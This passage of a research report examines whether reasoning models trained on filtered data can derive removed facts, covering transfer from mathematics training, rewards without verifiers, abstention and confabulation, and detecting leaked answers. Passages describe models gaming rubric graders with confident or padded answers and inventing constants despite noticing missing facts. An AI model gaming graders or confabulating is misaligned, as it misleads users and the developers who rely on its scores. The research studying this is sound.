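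These results don't set an upper limit on what models can add. The participants had eight weeks and only four hours of training in using language models, and people with more experience might have got more out of them. The models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. The trial therefore can't show how much a current model would help, or what would happen if robots did the practical work. But the researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, which made some things easier than they would be elsewhere.

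## Whether reasoning skill carries over to sciences without automatic checks

Developers first trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. Training on 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each requires checking 160,000 answers. A computer can compare that many numbers with an answer key almost instantly, but running 160,000 laboratory experiments would be impractical. A model working out a filtered fact in biology or chemistry would therefore rely largely on reasoning it learned in other subjects.

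Some of that reasoning should be useful anywhere. Mathematics problems give a model practice in splitting a question into parts, checking its work and going back when a result looks wrong. If asked why a cake collapses in La Paz, the model could separate the effect of low air pressure on the gas bubbles from its effect on evaporation. But practicing algebra doesn't teach it the temperature at which egg proteins set, which it also needs to predict when the cake will hold its shape.

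### What mathematics training does for other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions.

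Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with each method on the same mathematics questions. Fine-tuning trained it to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, while reinforcement learning rewarded it based only on its final answers.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
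| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a given passage) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the GPQA score by 15 points and the HeadQA score by less than 3, probably because many GPQA questions in physics and chemistry involve calculation, while HeadQA's healthcare exam questions depend more on medical knowledge. Part of every gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form, since the original model scored only 10% on CoQA, where the passage provided contains the information needed to answer.

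Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in other subjects by that in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, this gave about 80% on reasoning tests outside mathematics, but most of that came from a planning test where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The same calculation for GPQA and HeadQA alone gives about 12%.

The researchers also found that reinforcement learning mainly made logical words such as "But" and "So" more likely, while fine-tuning did the same for many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the problem. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning on mathematics changes how a model reasons but not most of its knowledge of other subjects.

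### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model could score low on a science test because it lacks the facts or because it reasons badly about them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They built SciReas, a collection of reasoning-heavy questions from ten scientific benchmarks, and gave models some of the facts needed to answer them.

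To get these facts, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question and then extract general statements from its own reasoning trace. They put these "knowledge ingredients" in the other model's prompt. For a question about cakes, an ingredient might be that gas expands when the pressure around it falls. Ingredients were not allowed to mention details of the question or give away the answer, and a manual review of those from 100 traces found none that did.

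The researchers tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on about 462,000 of R1's solutions to mathematics problems. These are the results on GPQA:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| Original model with R1's facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning, with R1's facts | 53.5% | 53.8% |

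Giving the original models R1's facts helped them more than fine-tuning on mathematics did. Fine-tuning on science solutions didn't close the gap either, since the best fine-tuned Qwen model still scored only 41.6% without the facts. But the fine-tuned models made better use of the facts when they had them, so the benefits of the facts and the fine-tuning added up.

Li and colleagues treat the scores with R1's facts as an upper bound. R1 is a stronger model and had already worked on the same question, so the weaker model received facts selected for their relevance. A filtered model given a page of general chemistry would still have to work out which facts were relevant.

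On LabBench, a set of biology research tasks, mathematics fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score slightly, from 32.4% to 30.2%. R1's facts raised both versions to about 41%, so the fine-tuning didn't help Qwen use them either. Llama benefited a little. Reasoning learned from mathematics may therefore carry over less well to practical biology than to exam questions in the physical sciences.

Some of the benefit of mathematics fine-tuning was better recall. The researchers tested both the original and fine-tuned Qwen models on facts from the fine-tuned model's traces. For questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, each version answered about 82% of these fact checks correctly, so fine-tuning had probably not taught the model the facts. Yet the original model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when its prompt included these facts, compared with 59.0% when it included facts from its own traces. The fine-tuned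 model was better at recalling relevant facts that both versions had learned. This would not help with a fact that a filter has removed completely.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right.

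With one attempt per problem, trained models beat the base models they started from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so the base models' gains weren't mainly luck.

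Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes some correct solutions more likely but causes the model to lose the ability to produce others. By contrast, imitating a stronger model's solutions could teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Yue and colleagues left open what happens when the starting model can already reason at length. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models given further reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, with the reasoning models they started from. The study divides each gain into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and "reach". Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems that only the starting model could solve. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics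 problems.

The training made models more reliable in physics, a subject they had hardly practised. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the starting model usually finished in time, and in all 16 the trained version was right more often when it finished. This added 3.2 points on average. So some skill from mathematics carried over to physics, but mostly on problems that the starting model could sometimes solve.

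Yang also trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in five ways. Supplying the set-up changed the model's behaviour during training, but the study could not show that it helped with new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The experiment was small, so it is weak evidence that such help never works.

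Two other studies suggest that the ability is mostly present before reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training, and reports that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice of word wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME problems. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain.

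The best evidence on the other side is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Its method raised the share of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But before each round of reinforcement learning, the models imitated a teacher's solutions to some problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability. The new ability may have come from the teacher, which would fit Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation.

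The experiment closest to filtering, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), varied how often a kind of context appeared in pretraining and then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning failed when pretraining exposure was close to zero, but generalised well when the context made up more than about 1% of the pretraining data. A thorough filter would leave exposure to its subject close to zero. However, a filtered subject shares most of its vocabulary and principles with the remaining science, so it may be more familiar to the model than the unseen contexts in this experiment.

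Reinforcement learning could undermine filtering even if it only made a model's existing answers likelier. Suppose a base model correctly derives a missing fact once in 200 attempts, and training raises this to one in four. A user who can't check the answers would never pick out the one correct attempt in 200. At one in four, if the wrong answers differ from one another, the user could probably find the correct one by choosing the most common answer. Deriving a fact usually means combining things the model knows, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites studies that argue reinforcement learning can create new combinations of this kind.

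*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that reinforcement learning methods of this kind make no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers. A model could still earn a reward by luckily guessing a missing arbitrary fact, such as a catalogue number, but learning that fact would not help it guess others.

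### Rewards where no program can check the answer

Developers who want to train reasoning directly in biology or chemistry need a substitute for the verifier. The simplest is a reference answer taken from a textbook or research paper. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn about 77,700 research articles into 345,000 biology questions, most of them multiple-choice. After training on this material, a model with 8 billion weights improved by 9.12% on biology benchmarks.

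Hsu and colleagues built the collection partly because earlier ones matched current research poorly. About 45% of the recent biology papers they sampled were on computational biology, compared with 0.6% of the biology questions in a collection drawn from university textbooks. Botany made up 0.6% of the papers and 15.7% of those questions. They also note that research papers mostly describe experiments and observations, and rarely set out reasoning the way mathematical texts do.

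A model can earn a reward for matching the reference answer without reasoning well. If it guesses among four options, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99

If a model guesses the right answer by luck, training would strengthen the faulty reasoning that came before the guess. The effects of lucky guesses should partly cancel out over many questions, but those of a shortcut that works repeatedly, such as choosing the longest option, would not. Answers to open questions are harder to guess, though a program that looks for an exact match may reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

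Reference answers also contain facts. Hsu and colleagues drew on research papers partly so that training could expand what a model knows. If a developer filtered a subject out of the pretraining data but not out of questions like these, training on them could teach the model the subject anyway.

A rubric makes it possible to grade longer answers. Experts or a model list what a good answer should contain, and another model marks each attempt against the list. A rubric for the cake in La Paz might give one point for mentioning air pressure, one for using less baking powder and one for adding liquid. The model being trained could earn all three points by listing every common adjustment, including some that would ruin the cake. It could also learn to write in a confident style that gets higher marks from the marking model. Penalties for wrong advice help only if the marking model can recognise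 the errors, and it might miss them if its pretraining data was filtered in the same way.

A program can calculate rewards for some chemistry problems. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used such rewards to train ether0, a model with 24 billion weights that answers chemistry questions with molecular structures (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). It was trained on about 640,000 problems based on experimental data. For some tasks, the reward depended on a recorded result. For others, a program checked the proposed molecule, for instance to see whether it had the required formula.

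A checking program that only counts atoms would accept a structure too unstable to exist. If the reward comes from a second model that predicts solubility, training will favour molecules whose solubility that model overestimates. Developers can add a check for each loophole they notice, but the checks cover only the chemistry that somebody has already measured or written into a program.

Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 needed no additional pretraining on chemistry, which suggests that rewards of this kind can turn a general model into a capable specialist. But the general model's training data already included ordinary chemistry, and the hundreds of thousands of problems added more. The result therefore provides little evidence about a subject for which a developer has removed both the texts and the answers.

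### Making up for gaps in pretraining

Even with good rewards, later training may not replace what a model missed in pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 8 billion weights, some on ordinary text alone and some on a mixture containing 20% worked problems and other reasoning data. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning data with supervised learning, and put the weakest and the strongest through reinforcement learning. After this last stage, the model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9%, and the other averaged 56.7%.

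The researchers also doubled the weaker model's fine-tuning to help it catch up. Its average score rose from 26.6% to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data. In science, however, it scored 40.7%, about the same as that model's 40.0%, while the models pretrained on larger and more varied reasoning data scored much higher, at 50.7% and 53.7%.

Akter and colleagues' science results suggest that fine-tuning can partly compensate for a weak foundation, although they conclude that it can't. Their experiment also differs from filtering, because their weaker model lacked worked problems, mainly in mathematics, whereas filtering can leave all of those in the training data and remove the facts of one subject.

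In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied facts that a model knows but has never used in reasoning. They taught small models invented relationships between people, one statement at a time, and showed the models worked examples that used only some of those relationships. The models then had to follow chains of two to four relationships, each including at least one that was missing from the worked examples.

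Models trained on a mixture of single statements and worked examples did better than models trained on either alone. They could apply the reasoning they had practised to facts learned only as isolated statements, although the best accuracy fell as more facts were missing from the examples. A filtered model would be in a similar position when it uses general chemistry to reason about an unfamiliar subject. Huang and colleagues also found that longer chains of reasoning generally required a larger share of plain facts in training, so practice in reasoning could not replace the facts.

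A developer can supply missing basics in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing the data for this stage based on the skills that reinforcement learning will later combine. Choosing data this way for a filtered subject would undo the filter, but data that teaches general laboratory arithmetic or chemical reasoning might also make derivations in that subject easier, even if it never mentions the subject.

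### Mathematics in 2026

Reasoning can go far in mathematics, where checking is easy. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

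In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

Checking contributes to these two results at different points. A model working on a FrontierMath problem has to settle on an answer without being told whether it is right, so the score reflects reasoning it can do by itself. Checking helped earlier, in training, because such models are usually trained with rewards from problems with known answers. For the manuscripts, Lean also checks the finished work. A model can make many failed attempts at a proof and keep the one that passes. The proof's length also no longer matters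 in the way it did for the 100-day calculation of Ceres's position, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

Lean accepts a proof if the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. In mathematics, that check is nearly sufficient because the answers are determined by premises the model has. A filtered model could likewise derive a missing fact when the knowledge it retains determines that fact, and progress since 2025 suggests that models can now complete much longer derivations of this kind.

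Lean cannot check whether an assumption about the world is true. It could verify every step in deriving water's boiling point of 88 °C from the air pressure in La Paz, but it would also verify a derivation of 100 °C if the model had used sea-level pressure instead.

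## What reasoning models do when they lack a needed fact

When a model lacks a fact it needs for a derivation, it can make a false assumption in its place. Suppose a user tells a model trained on filtered data that potatoes take 20 minutes to boil at sea level, and asks how long they take in La Paz. The model works out from physics that water boils there at 88 °C. It then needs to know how much more slowly potatoes soften at 88 °C than at 100 °C, but the filter removed every document giving that figure.

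The model could abstain, and tell the user that it doesn't know how softening depends on temperature. It could state an assumption: if softening takes twice as long for every 10 °C drop, the potatoes need about 46 minutes. It could estimate, on the grounds that many chemical reactions slow by a factor of 2 to 3 for every 10 °C drop, and give a range of 46 to 75 minutes. Or it could confabulate, by writing that potatoes are known to take 1.5 times as long for every 10 °C drop, and then calculate

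20 × 1.5^1.2 ≈ 33 minutes

The exponent is 1.2 because the temperature is 12 °C lower. The physics and arithmetic are right, and 33 minutes sounds reasonable. But the factor of 1.5 is invented. It looks like any other fact from a cookbook, and rechecking the calculation would not reveal the problem. If the true factor were 3, the potatoes would still be hard after 33 minutes.

### Why training favours guessing

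In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining alone produces some errors of this kind, as the monofact argument implies. The researchers attribute their persistence to how models are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

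Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) For a guess at Andromeda's catalogue number, which is right 1 time in 110, right-or-wrong marking gives an expected score of about 0.01, but a penalty of 1 point lowers it to −0.98.

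Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding penalties to these tests and stating the threshold t in the instructions, because a separate hallucination test would do little to change what developers aim for.

The usual reward in reinforcement learning has the same flaw. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in 15 of 16 attempts at a question and guesses correctly in the other. Under the DeepSeek-R1 formula given earlier, the correct guess gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each "I don't know" gets −0.26, the same as a wrong answer would. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this kind of training selects against declining to answer on every type of question it covers.

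Training can also affect calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated, and they reprint results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. They argue that a model doesn't have to make things up, because a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" for every other question.

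### When longer thinking only produces more answers

Longer reasoning might help a model detect that it lacks a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions. They lengthened the reasoning by raising a model's effort setting or token budget, or by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

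For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The gains came mainly from increasing reasoning from a low level. On SimpleQA, two Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than 6 percentage points as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. This fits the earlier evidence that switching reasoning on improved recall, but making it longer soon stopped helping.

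Extra reasoning mostly changed how willing the models were to answer, and it often made wrong answers more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95.0% were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided became abstentions rather than correct answers.

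The link between willingness and error is simple:

share of questions answered wrongly = share answered × share of answers that are wrong

A model that has learned only the length of Messier's catalogue will be wrong 99% of the time when it guesses an object's catalogue number. If it answers 30% of such questions, it gets about 30% of all the questions wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 90%, it gets about 89% wrong, though it has no more information than before. Zhao and colleagues also prove the limit on arbitrary facts that the entropy argument gave earlier.

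The researchers suggest that confirmation bias contributes to the extra answers. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b was trying to recall when a researcher received an honour from an AI society. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it started with "maybe in 2005", mentioned checking the man's CV, which it had no way to open, made up supporting details, and ended with the wrong answer, "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

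The researchers also report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through SimpleQA traces at low effort, but only 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. The model apparently took longer to reach its wrong answer, then spent much longer repeating it. The repetition fits confirmation bias, but the researchers didn't test whether the model would have abstained without the invented details.

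Another experiment tested GPT-5 mini on hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. A filtered model with no search tool is in the same position as GPT-5 mini without search whenever it lacks an arbitrary fact.

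### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with 20 sets of questions and 20 models. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others lack a necessary detail. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

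One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the same training had improved accuracy. Raising one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

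Two pairs of models are a small basis for a general claim, but other evidence in the study supports it. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages after pretraining improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made it worse. In the version tested, that stage rewarded the model for answering mathematics problems correctly and following checkable instructions.

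*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of models. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning models were worse at it. The study also tested people on some of the questions. The 83 participants who passed an attention check abstained more reliably than the reasoning models, and took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones.

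A model that fails to abstain may not have detected that a fact was missing, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found many expressions of doubt in reasoning traces that ended in a definite answer, and some models then invented the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems without indicating this in their output. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of a trace.

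In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured failure to notice missing information separately from failure to abstain after noticing it. Training a Qwen3 reasoning model to abstain on problems with a missing premise raised its abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. The trained model noticed the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so in about one case in seven it recognised the problem but still answered.

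### How current models differ

Models from 2026 differ enormously in how often they abstain. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question included an option to abstain and had two versions, one with the correct answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. The table shows four of the eight models, all at high reasoning effort. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the published rates.

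| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained with correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol got the most questions right because it almost always answered. GPT-6 Astra got far fewer right, but when it answered a question whose correct answer was available, it was right about nine times in ten. Astra's answers would be much more useful to someone who can't check them.

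Removing the correct answer from the options raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average across the eight models. Astra still chose a wrong option about a quarter of the time when the correct answer was removed. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the correct answer is present, which is a harsh standard for a model whose training data lacked the finding. No Arctic experts checked the questions, so some answer keys may be wrong.

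Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures the same tendency with open questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the company's benchmark, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. In the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, that share was only 4%, so declining to answer when a fact is missing is evidently a separate skill from knowing many facts.

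The effect of reasoning on abstention varies by model. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on than off, especially on obscure topics, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The 2025 finding that reasoning training harms abstention therefore reflects how some developers trained their models, and others seem to have avoided the problem.

### Training models to abstain

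The simplest remedy is to change the reward. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence for every question, and proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining to each question's difficulty.

Getting the penalty right can be difficult in practice. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model with 1.5 billion weights was right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered. On average, guessing and abstaining should therefore break even at a penalty of

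0.701 / (1 − 0.701) ≈ 2.34

The model kept answering when trained with a lower penalty, but with a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before this training. If it had judged each problem separately, it should have kept answering the ones it could reliably solve. It had instead learned to decline whether or not it could solve the problem, although a larger model might not learn this.

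Gu and colleagues train a model to decide whether it has enough information before it begins to solve a problem. If it decides it doesn't, it has to stop and abstain. It loses a point for declining an answerable question. After this training, models that noticed missing information abstained nearly every time. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalise any reasoning that continues after the model has established whether information is missing. The penalty improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning traces 44% shorter, with little loss on answerable questions.

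*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to explain what is missing after it declines to answer. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews recent methods and notes that most of this research uses problems with a deleted premise or a checkable answer. A developer can generate thousands of such problems. It's less clear how to reward a model for recognising that it lacks a fact about biology, since the developer would have to know what the model knows.

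### Whether a filter benefits from confabulation

When a subject has been filtered from the training data, a model that confabulates may be safer than one that abstains. A user who can't check the potato answer of 33 minutes has no warning that it depends on an invented number. If the model instead abstains and identifies the missing fact, which is how softening slows at lower temperatures, the user learns what to look up. The rest of the derivation is sound, so a single search could complete it. A model that states its assumption reveals just as much and also gives the user a formula for the correct number.

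On unfiltered subjects, users want a model that can't answer a question to help them find the answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines a question tells the user where to find reliable information. On a filtered subject, this would partly defeat the filter's purpose by directing users to the information it removed. A developer could train the model to decline without naming the missing fact, but this would make it less helpful to people with harmless questions.

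Users may be able to detect a gap even when the model confabulates. If models usually notice missing information early in their reasoning, a user who can read the trace may find the missing fact named there, even when the final answer is confident. The user can also ask the same question several times. An invented constant may change between attempts, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did, and the step where the attempts disagree shows where the model is guessing. Repeating the question doesn't help if the model invents the same number every time.

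When a model abstains and names the fact it lacks, how much this helps the user depends on the fact. If any cookbook contains it, naming it saves the user most of the work. If finding it requires boiling potatoes in La Paz, the user knows which experiment to run but still has to run it. A developer who relied on confabulation instead would have trouble confining it to one subject, because a model that has learned to guess about potatoes will probably also guess the dose for a dog whose weight it doesn't know.

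It is hard to predict from these benchmarks how a filtered model would respond. A careful reader can see that the question about the dog doesn't give the dog's weight. But a question about potatoes in La Paz is complete, and only the model's knowledge of the answer is missing, so the model can't discover what it lacks by reading the question carefully.

Questions about invented things are a closer match, but an invented name is itself a clue. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models made up an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent term meant, and failed to recognise that it didn't exist 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it existed. The words "potato", "boil" and "La Paz" would be familiar to a filtered model, so they wouldn't provide that clue, and its knowledge of cooking at sea level could make a guess seem well founded. *PhantomBench* also found that models which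 often abstained on invented terms tended to abstain more on real ones, so a good score may partly reflect general caution.

The Arctic questions avoid this problem because they concern real findings, but they include abstention as an answer choice, which users' questions normally don't. A more direct test would ask a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same open-ended questions. If the filtered model gave fewer right answers but abstained no more often, it would be guessing when it lacked the facts.

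## How to tell a derivation from recall or leaked data

A filtered model may answer 88 °C to the La Paz question and show a correct calculation without having derived the number. It may have recalled 88 °C from a travel diary that the filter missed and then worked backwards, perhaps by choosing an air pressure that gives that result. To credit the model with a derivation, a tester has to rule out leaks and check whether the answer depended on the calculation.

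### Ways the answer can leak in

A fact can reach a model by several routes that a filter on the pretraining text may not cover:

| Leak | Example |
|---|---|
| A document the filter missed | A mountaineer's memoir that gives the boiling point once |
| A paraphrase | A diary that says the kettle boils "twelve degrees early" |
| A translation | A Bolivian school textbook, which an English keyword list would pass |
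| Later training data | A physics exercise about La Paz, with its answer, among the questions for reinforcement learning |
| A hint in the prompt | A user who asks why water there boils "just below 90 °C" |
| The answer choices | Options of 45, 88, 130 and 210 °C |

Later training data is easy to overlook because developers often collect it separately from the pretraining text. Answer choices can also give away a lot. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, an open model, about events that took place after its release. They kept only the questions that three versions of the model got wrong in all 33 attempts at answering in their own words. When the researchers added four answer choices, the largest version picked the right one 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model presumably ruled out options that sounded implausible, which takes neither memory of the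 event nor a derivation.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training text for the answer. Outsiders can rarely do this, because companies seldom publish the text they train their models on. Ye and colleagues chose OLMo 2 because its developers published its training text.

The researchers searched the model's pretraining text for exact matches to the names of people, places and academic concepts. They then wrote questions about names that appeared very often and names that appeared exactly once. The largest model answered 80 to 83% of these questions correctly, compared with 44% of the questions about events after its release. Part of that gap exists because the researchers discarded every question about later events that any version of the model could answer, a bias they acknowledge.

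To claim that a model derived a fact, a tester needs a correct answer about something the model never saw. Ye and colleagues count such an answer as generalisation if the model is confident and gives the same answer every time, and as luck otherwise. This distinction doesn't help if the tester's search missed a document containing the fact, since leaked facts can also produce confident and consistent answers.

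Exact matching can miss leaked data. A search for "La Paz" near "88 °C" would find the Bolivian textbook as well as an English one, but not a diary that gives the temperature as 190 °F. Exact matching also misses hints spread over many documents, like the distances that revealed the identity of City 50337. So finding no match doesn't establish that nothing leaked. Finding one doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer either, because a model may learn nothing from a single mention.

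*LUMOS* compares whole sets of questions and doesn't trace individual answers to training documents. A tool could try to trace them by searching the training data for passages that share long runs of words with the model's output, but it would miss the source if the model had learned the fact and reworded it.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't replace searching its training data. The largest OLMo 2 model correctly judged whether its answers were right or wrong in about 80 to 84% of cases on material it had seen, but in only 53 to 55% on later events, where guessing would get 50%. The smallest model scored 28 to 34% on seen material and 61 to 66% on later events, close to what it would get by calling every answer wrong.

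### Token probabilities and models trained on old text

A tester who can't search the training text may still be able to measure how much a statement surprises the model. A model gives each next token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability P of the whole statement. The usual measure of surprise is

bits per byte = −log₂ P / length of the statement in bytes

Text that a model has seen before tends to have low surprisal, meaning that the model gives it a high probability. Researchers measure surprisal in models trained only on old documents, which should contain nothing about later events. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its surprisal on descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. For this model and others trained on old text, surprisal was higher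 for events after their cutoff dates, while for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat. Some of the increase probably comes from unfamiliar words, since any sentence about a satellite would have high surprisal for a model trained on text up to 1913.

The measure works much better for hundreds of events than for one fact. Suppose a 60-byte sentence gives the boiling point of water in La Paz, and a model that has learned only the physics assigns equal probability to eight values. Memorising the right value would lower its loss on the sentence by 3 bits, or 0.05 bits per byte. Slightly unusual wording elsewhere in the sentence could hide that difference.

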